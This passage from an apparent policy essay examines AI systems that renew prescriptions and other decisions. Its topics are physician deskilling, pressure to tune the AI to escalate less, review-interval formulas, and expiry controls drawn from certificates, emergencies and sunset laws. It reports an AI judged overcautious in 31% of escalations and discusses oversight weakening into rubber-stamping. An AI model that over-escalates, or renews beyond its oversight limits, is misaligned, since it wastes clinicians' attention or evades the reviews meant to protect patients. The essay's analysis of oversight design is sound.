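Even an attentive reviewer needs to know what to look for. The doctor who first prescribed a drug may have retired by the twentieth renewal, and a company may have replaced the manager who chose a supplier. Their successors can check that a renewal matches the original decision, but they may not know which alternatives the original decision-maker rejected, or why. If the AI has handled every renewal since, nobody in the organization may have thought the choice through in years.

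The people who remain may also lose skill through lack of practice. The most prominent evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four centers in Poland, where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. The researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, 1,443 in total. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The Hospitalist quotes the researchers as saying that the drop appeared in several centers and among most of the doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

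Other experts doubt that AI was the cause. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani points out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Osmani also questions whether someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits. Allan Tucker notes that the department went through major changes during the study.

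van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, offer a milder interpretation. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practice that part less and put their attention elsewhere, which they call skill reallocation. They consider this unsafe only if the organization fails to preserve the skills it needs when the tool is missing or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate measurements of performance with and without it. In reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their own study as hypothesis-generating.

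A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters went from 28.3% before the period to 27.2% afterwards among the six experienced doctors, and from 31.9% to 36.3% among the seven less experienced ones. Neither change was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

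The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. Their trial also measured larger polyps instead of adenomas, and several of the less experienced doctors did few colonoscopies in the last phase, so it could have missed a small effect.

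Physicians who review AI renewals would be in the same position as the doctors in the Polish study, because they would make some decisions alone while the AI handled most of the rest. Neither study measured prescribing, which depends more on conversation and judgment than on spotting something on a screen. A clinic could test whether prescribing skill declines by giving its physicians similar patient cases every six months, without AI recommendations, and comparing their decisions with those of physicians who don't use the system.

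### Pressure to escalate less

Physicians judged 31% of the escalations from Doctronic's AI overcautious. Tuning the AI in response could make it too ready to renew, because physicians notice needless escalations sooner than unsafe renewals. Patients who wait unnecessarily for a physician add to the pressure to escalate less.

When physicians judge that an escalation was overcautious, they are also relying partly on hindsight. Suppose the AI escalates 100 patients who report dizziness, and 95 turn out to be fine. The physicians could call those 95 escalations overcautious, but nobody knew beforehand which five patients needed help. Unless the AI found a better way to tell the patients apart, it could avoid the complaints only by escalating none of the 100.

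One argument for reducing escalations is that needless ones do harm by using up the attention that hard cases need. Whether a reduction helps depends on how many justified escalations it also removes. At Doctronic's early rates, 1,000 requests would produce 280 escalations, of which 87 would be needless and 193 justified. Suppose the company tunes the AI to make 100 fewer escalations, and this removes 75 needless ones and 25 justified ones. The AI would then renew those 25 cases itself, and a 5% sample would include about one of them.

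If physicians handled 60% of the justified escalations correctly before the change, they got 116 right. With 168 justified escalations left, they need to handle 69% correctly to do as well as before. The change is worthwhile if the lighter workload raises their accuracy above 69%, or if the tuning removes fewer justified cases than the example assumes.

Some of the evidence on attention supports the reply. Anthropic's testers noticed less as they saw more prompts, and the baggage experiment suggests that people search better when there is more to find. But that experiment compared targets appearing 1% and 50% of the time, while in the worked example the share of justified escalations rises only from 69% to 93%. Physicians who already find a real problem in two of three cases probably have less attention to regain than programmers who approve 97% of prompts.

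Yan's experiment is a more direct comparison, and its result is evidence against the reply. People who approved every action saw 18 prompts, seven of them for excessive actions. People with the AI screen saw 10, including the same seven. Fewer needless prompts should have made them more careful, but they approved 46% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% in the first group. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the result is weak evidence about a physician's full working day.

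A company could settle the question for its own system by randomly assigning patients to the current escalation threshold or a looser one. Independent clinicians would make fresh decisions on a random sample of cases from both groups, including ones the AI renewed without asking anyone, and the company would follow the patients for several cycles. It would compare the groups by the number of unsafe renewals and wrongly stopped drugs per 1,000 patients. It could also plant a few known errors among the escalations to test whether physicians with fewer cases notice more. The company couldn't settle the question by measuring the share of escalations that physicians call overcautious, because that share would fall to zero if the AI never escalated anything.

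## Expiry dates, renewal limits and fresh decisions

An arrangement that continues until somebody notices a problem depends on people paying attention, and their attention fades. Designers can instead require the system to hand the matter back to a person. The homeowner could write any of four such controls into the insurance assistant's permission:

| Control | Instruction to the assistant | Main weakness |
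|---|---|---|
| Fixed end date | This permission ends on December 31, 2029 | A premise can fail in 2027 |
| Renewal limit | Renew at most three times | The time this allows depends on the length of a cycle |
| Trigger | Ask me if I let out a room | Someone has to list the fact and detect the change |
| Random selection | Each year there is a 10% chance that I must choose again | Chance may never pick this policy |

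An expiry date and a limit on the number of renewals can give very different results. Four renewals of a prescription last 120 days if each is for 30 days, and 360 days if each is for 90. An expiry date is usually better when the premises of the decision become outdated, while a renewal limit makes more sense when each renewal adds its own risk, as with repeated short courses of a steroid.

Random selection doesn't limit how many times a decision can be renewed without a physician deciding afresh. If each renewal has a 5% chance of going to a physician for a fresh decision, 36% of patients will still not have had one after 20 renewals. Random selection is useful for measuring how often the other controls fail. If physicians decide 200 randomly chosen cases afresh and reach a different answer in 12, about 6% of the decisions in force may need changing, with a plausible range of roughly 3%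 to 10%.

Some of those 12 would be ordinary differences of opinion. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides report that physicians reviewing Doctronic's renewals agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. A second physician would therefore have to decide the same 200 cases, to show how often two physicians disagree when neither decision is out of date.

### End dates that move

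Almost every decision that comes up for renewal already has an end date, but renewing it usually moves that date. In the notation of the first section, a renewal turns (c, t) into (c, t + k). The homeowner's policy never has more than a year left to run, but repeated renewals can keep it in force for 30 years. In most US states, a prescription for an ordinary drug also expires a year after the prescriber writes it, but an AI renewal sends the pharmacy a new prescription, which starts a new year.

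With a fixed end date, the person also sets a limit, L, when making the original decision. A renewal then turns (c, t) into (c, min(t + k, L)), so the assistant can extend the policy only up to L. Setting a new L requires a fresh decision. Utah's permission for Doctronic works this way, since the company can extend it only once.

The limit has to apply to the whole chain of renewals. If the software stores it with the latest renewal, a copying error or a new account could reset the count. The count would also restart for a patient who switched AI services, unless both services counted from a physician's last decision.

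### How often to ask again

Asking people too often wastes their time, and asking too rarely leaves stale decisions in force. Suppose each review costs R, the premises of a decision fail at a rate of r per year, and a stale decision does harm worth h for each year it stays in force. If reviews happen every T years, they cost R/T a year. A premise that fails at a random moment waits T/2 on average for the next review, so stale decisions cost hrT/2 a year. The total is:

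C(T) = R/T + hrT/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at:

T = √(2R/(hr))

Stock managers use the same formula to decide how often to reorder goods. If a review costs $40, premises fail at a rate of 0.1 per year and a stale decision does $2,000 of harm a year, the best interval between reviews is 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months.

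| Time between reviews | Cost of reviews per year | Cost of stale decisions per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $480 | $8 | $488 |
| 3 months | $160 | $25 | $185 |
| 7.6 months | $63 | $63 | $126 |
| 12 months | $40 | $100 | $140 |
| 24 months | $20 | $200 | $220 |

Rough estimates are good enough, because the total changes slowly near its lowest point. Doubling or halving the best interval raises the total by only 25%. Because of the square root, a designer who underestimates the harm by a factor of four will choose an interval only twice as long as it should be.

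The formula assumes that premises fail at a constant rate, that harm builds up steadily and stops once someone corrects the decision, and that nobody notices a failure between reviews. It also assumes that failures are rare enough to ignore the chance of two in one interval, and that every review catches every failure.

The last assumption is the least realistic. If each review catches a failure with probability q, regardless of how many earlier reviews missed it, the average wait grows from T/2 to T(1/q − 1/2). When q is 60%, the best interval in the example falls to about five months and the total cost rises from $126 to $193.

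Triggers allow longer intervals between scheduled reviews. If software immediately detected three-quarters of the failures in the example, scheduled reviews would have to catch only the rest, and the best interval would double to about 15 months. The total cost would fall by nearly half, even including the extra reviews that the triggers cause.

### When the harm is permanent

The formula is least useful for severe harm. Suppose a stale decision has a 5% chance per year of causing a permanent injury, and a regulator values that injury at $1 million. The harm, h, is $50,000 a year, and the best interval is 46 days. But among 10,000 patients, about three would still be permanently injured each year because, under the formula, those injuries cost less than the reviews that would prevent them.

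A regulator who found this unacceptable could first set a maximum risk and then choose the review interval to meet it. At any moment, about rT/2 of the patients are on a stale decision. Keeping that share below 0.1% would require a review roughly every week, which is impractical for a physician but may be possible for software that checks a laboratory database.

For some harms, no interval between reviews is short enough. A woman taking lisinopril who becomes pregnant needs to stop the drug promptly, and a review four months later can't undo harm to the fetus. For such risks, the system has to check before every renewal and respond as soon as it detects a change. If it can't detect the change reliably, it shouldn't be allowed to renew the drug.

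### Utah's proposed schedules

In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed the first specific intervals between physician visits for Doctronic's patients, covering a few higher-risk drugs.

The schedule for apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which all reduce blood clotting, starts with a 30-day supply. The patient must see a physician at about day 90 and have a physician's review twice a year after that. The system releases a renewal only if current laboratory results are on file.

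Before every refill, the AI would also ask about signs of bleeding, such as unusual bruising or blood in the urine, and about neurological symptoms that could mean bleeding in the brain. It would ask whether the patient had recently started aspirin or a painkiller such as naproxen, and whether they had recently undergone an invasive procedure or had one planned. If the patient answered "yes" to any question, the case would go to a physician.

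The proposal therefore combines triggers with reviews that AI renewals cannot postpone. With 90-day supplies, the AI could make only one renewal between the twice-yearly reviews. At the day-90 visit, the physician would have to reassess the patient's kidneys and whether the patient still needs the drug. Checking for continued need matters most for clopidogrel, which doctors often prescribe for only 6 to 12 months after fitting a stent in a heart artery, because a patient could pass every safety question and still be taking it without a good reason.

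The formula gives a rough check on the six-month interval. If a visit costs $150 and premises fail at a rate of 0.1 per year, six months is the best interval when a stale decision does $12,000 of harm a year. That much harm is plausible for drugs that can cause a serious bleed, although the office did not publish a calculation.

The proposal for chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug, is weaker. It requires a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90 to check blood pressure and electrolytes (salts such as potassium). It requires no later visits, so after day 90 the only limit on the chain of refills would be the unspecified one in the original agreement, even though chlorthalidone can lower potassium at any time.

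It is unclear whether Utah adopted these schedules. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that on May 21 Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, went over the changes made since the board's complaint. He updated the board again on June 18, but neither set of minutes describes the changes. The state's slides list "one drug removed from formulary" and "clarification of process on certain drugs", without naming the drugs.

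The removed drug is probably flecainide, a treatment for irregular heartbeats, because the office had proposed removing it. Fierce Healthcare later counted 191 drugs in the pilot, one fewer than the signed agreement listed. The "clarification" could refer to the new schedules or to a much milder change, such as extra questions in the AI's interview. Until the state publishes the amended protocol, the schedules are best treated as proposals.

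### How website certificates expire

Website security certificates are one kind of permission that software already renews on a very large scale. A certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the real site. A certificate authority issues it after checking that the applicant controls the site's domain name. Many sites then renew their certificates with no person involved.

A certificate authority issues a certificate on the basis that the holder controls the domain, but the holder can later lose that control. A company that sells its domain may still hold a valid certificate, which would help it impersonate the new owner. Certificate authorities can revoke a certificate, but browsers don't always detect the revocation, so the industry relies heavily on expiry.

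In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers set common rules, voted to shorten two separate limits. The first is how long a certificate can last. The second is how long an authority may reuse an earlier check of the domain when it issues another certificate. Adding them together gives the longest time that a certificate can remain valid after anyone last checked who controlled the domain:

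| Certificates issued | Maximum life | Reuse of an earlier check | Longest time from check to expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 15, 2026 | 398 days | 398 days | 796 days |
| From March 15, 2026 | 200 days | 200 days | 400 days |
| From March 15, 2027 | 100 days | 100 days | 200 days |
| From March 15, 2029 | 47 days | 10 days | 57 days |

Shortening certificates to 47 days while still letting sites reuse a check for 398 days would have allowed a site to renew eight times on one check. The evidence behind a new certificate could then have been more than a year old. A 90-day prescription has the same weakness if the AI accepts a blood test from two years ago, so Utah's proposal is right to require current laboratory values as well as regular visits.

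There is good evidence that shorter lifetimes reduce the problem. Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues (2023) found in *Stale TLS Certificates* that more than 15,000 new domains a day were affected by certificates that could let someone impersonate a domain they no longer controlled. They estimated that cutting the maximum certificate lifetime from 398 days to 90 would reduce this kind of access by 75%.

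Certificates can expire so quickly because checking a domain costs almost nothing. If a review in the earlier example cost one cent instead of $40, the best interval between reviews would be under four days. But the check covers only one premise, and a computer can test it. Nobody reconsiders whether the website should exist or whether the company running it is honest. Short certificate lives are a good model for rechecking a patient's potassium, but not for reconsidering whether the patient should take the drug.

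### Forty-six renewals of one emergency

A US president has to renew a national emergency to keep it in force, but doesn't have to reconsider the decision to declare it. Declaring an emergency gives the president access to special legal powers. In 1973, a Senate committee found that four old emergencies were still in force, the oldest from 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it.

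President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, ten days after militants took American hostages in Tehran. Iran released the hostages in January 1981. By November 2025, presidents had renewed the emergency 46 times. In the annual notices, which use much the same wording each year, presidents have long given reasons other than the hostages, including that relations with Iran are not back to normal.

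The Iran emergency is the oldest of many. By the end of 2025, presidents had declared about 90 emergencies under the act, and roughly half were still in force. Many of these support economic sanctions, and a president may have good reasons to keep sanctions for decades. Presidents have ended dozens of emergencies, so renewal isn't automatic. But renewing an emergency takes only a short notice, and letting it lapse could end sanctions that the president wants to keep.

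Congress was supposed to provide a second check. The act requires each chamber to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending each emergency, but for more than 40 years neither held such a vote. When both chambers voted in 2019 to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to fund a border wall, Trump vetoed the resolution. An emergency therefore continues if the president signs a renewal and Congress does nothing. Reformers have proposed that an emergency should end after 30 days unless Congress votes to approve it.

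### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators extend it. Many American states adopted such clauses in the late 1970s so that they would have to reconsider government agencies. Eventually 36 states passed broad sunset laws, but only 22 still used them by 1992.

Texas kept its system and invested in it. Most state agencies there are due for abolition every 12 years. Before that date, the agency must review itself, a separate commission's staff study it, and the commission holds public hearings. Since 1977, Texas has abolished about 40 agencies outright and merged about 50 others. The commission recommends keeping most agencies, but nearly always with changes.

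Those changes are better evidence of judgment than the number of agencies abolished, because a careful reviewer may decide to keep a useful agency. The Texas deadlines probably work better than those in the emergencies law because people outside the agency do the reviews and have months to do them. Texas also reviews only 20 to 30 agencies in each two-year session.

Extensions can be much more hurried. The UK's Coronavirus Act 2020 required a vote every six months on whether its temporary powers should continue. In September 2020, members of Parliament debated them for 90 minutes and kept them by 330 votes to 24. They could accept or reject the powers as a package but not amend them. *Review Procedures and Public Accountability in Sunset Legislation* (Davis, 1981) argued that even brief reviews improve accountability by recording who supported an extension.

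A deadline can serve purposes other than review. Kysar argued in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006) that temporary tax breaks let politicians collect support from the same businesses each time a break is due to expire. Congress extended the tax credit for research 16 times before making it permanent in 2015. It also put an end date on the 2001 tax cuts, largely to satisfy a Senate budget rule, and later made most of them permanent.

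Some deadlines pass with no effect. Expiry dates on programs' legal authorizations are supposed to make Congress reconsider those programs, but the Congressional Budget Office found that Congress provided $516 billion in 2024 for activities whose authorizations had expired.

Expiry can also end something without anyone deciding that it should, and this is no more a fresh decision than a renewal by routine signature. In March 2020, three American surveillance powers lapsed after the House of Representatives left without voting on a Senate extension. The powers ended because their supporters and opponents, who had both wanted changes, never agreed on a final bill.

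These cases suggest that a deadline creates an opportunity for judgment, and that the result depends on what the person has to do when the deadline arrives. However, the cases aren't a controlled comparison, and governments differ from clinics in many ways.

### Getting a fresh decision

A physician who signs a renewal form has agreed to continue the treatment, but may not have considered anything else. To make a fresh decision, as if the patient weren't already taking the drug, the physician also needs the current facts and some realistic alternatives.

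Suppose a signature costs $5 but catches only 5% of stale premises, while a fresh decision costs $40 and catches 90%. Under the earlier formula, with the same rates of failure and harm, the best schedule for signatures is one every 13 days, at a total cost of $279 a year. The best schedule for fresh decisions is one about every seven months, at $140 a year. This comparison understates the total cost of using signatures, because it assumes that a second signature has a new chance of catching what the first one missed.

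One way to get a fresh decision is to hide the current arrangement. The assistant could show the homeowner five insurance quotes without saying which company provides the current policy. This removes the advantage people tend to give to whatever they already have. The homeowner would choose a quote and then learn which policy was theirs. If they had picked a different one, they could decide whether the improvement was worth the trouble of switching.

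Hiding a medical treatment is harder, because the patient's condition may depend on it. If lisinopril is working, blood pressure will look normal, and a physician who doesn't know about the drug might reasonably prescribe nothing, so the file would need to include the blood pressure from before treatment. For a blood thinner, the physician could look at the patient's age, kidney function, heart rhythm and history of bleeding, write down what they would start today, and only then see the current prescription.

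When hiding isn't practical, reviewers can imagine a different starting point. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suggested asking people who oppose changing something in one direction whether they would also oppose changing it in the other. Someone who opposes both should be able to explain why the current level happens to be about right. For example, a physician who doesn't want to cut a patient's dose from 20 milligrams to 10 could ask whether they would raise it to 20 if the patient were already taking 10.

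A different reviewer can also help, since the person who made the original decision may want to defend it. The new reviewer can decide first and then read the original reasons, if they are on file.

Sometimes doctors can find out whether a patient still needs a treatment only by stopping it under supervision. Lewis, Marston and colleagues (2021), in *Maintenance or Discontinuation of Antidepressants in Primary Care*, studied 478 British patients who had taken antidepressants for a long time and felt well enough to consider stopping. Half continued, and the rest gradually switched to a placebo. Within a year, depression returned in 39% of those who continued and 56% of those who stopped.

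Continuing the prescription clearly protected some patients, but 44% of those who stopped did not relapse, and no review of the patients' files could have shown which of them would stay well. A physician can give a patient this figure and let them weigh the risk. An AI that can only renew, escalate or let the prescription run out can't supervise a gradual reduction, so it needs to refer patients who might benefit from one.

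Making every decision afresh would be too much work. In 1962, the US Department of Agriculture tried to justify its whole budget from zero, rather than starting from the previous year's spending. *Comprehensive versus Incremental Budgeting in the Department of Agriculture* (Wildavsky and Hammann, 1965) estimates that officials spent at least 180,000 hours on this, and attributes only a few small changes to it. Many of the programs were required by law or had strong political support, so reconsidering them made little difference.

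Fresh decisions are most useful where the answer could realistically change. A clinic might require one for every patient at a fixed interval, such as every two years, and for a small random sample in between. If physicians almost never changed anything, the clinic could plant errors to find out whether the treatments were right or the physicians were signing without checking.

### Lapses and delay

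Every end date creates a risk that something useful will stop without anyone deciding that it should. In December 2018, an expired certificate in software from the equipment maker Ericsson cut off mobile data for up to 32 million O2 customers in Britain for most of a day.

Utah's proposal includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, which carry prominent US warnings that stopping them early increases the risk of blood clots, including those that cause strokes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says waits for new-patient appointments in Utah can last weeks or months. If a patient can't get an appointment by day 90 and the AI refuses to renew, the safeguard could cause a stroke. The proposal doesn't specify what should happen in that case.

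The interval formula can include this risk in the cost of a review. If each review has a 2% chance of causing an accidental lapse that does $1,000 of harm, the risk adds $20 to the review's expected cost. A $40 review then costs $60, and the best interval rises from 7.6 months to 9.3. Reducing accidental lapses is usually better than reviewing less often, because it makes frequent reviews safer and cheaper.

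The simplest method is to start early. Websites with 90-day certificates commonly renew them after 60 days, which leaves a month to fix any problem. A clinic could similarly book the day-90 visit when it issues the first 30-day supply. It should also spread these visits out. If 1,000 patients join a service in the same month, all their visits will fall due three months later, and overworked physicians may start signing renewals without thinking.

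The American College of Physicians points out that a refill request can be an important opportunity to identify a worsening condition or a drug complication. A physician who sees the patient early, on day 75, can act on what they find before the supply runs out.

When a review is still overdue, a patient on a blood thinner should usually keep taking it briefly while the clinic finds an urgent appointment, unless they report bleeding or another warning sign. Pharmacists' emergency refills already work roughly like this.

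But if the AI can grant a second extension when the first runs out, the end date is no longer fixed, and patients could keep receiving medication indefinitely without ever seeing a physician. The system should allow one extension, of perhaps 14 days, and tell a named clinician on the day it starts. After that, only a clinician should be able to extend the supply, and the record should show whether they examined the patient or extended it only to prevent a gap.
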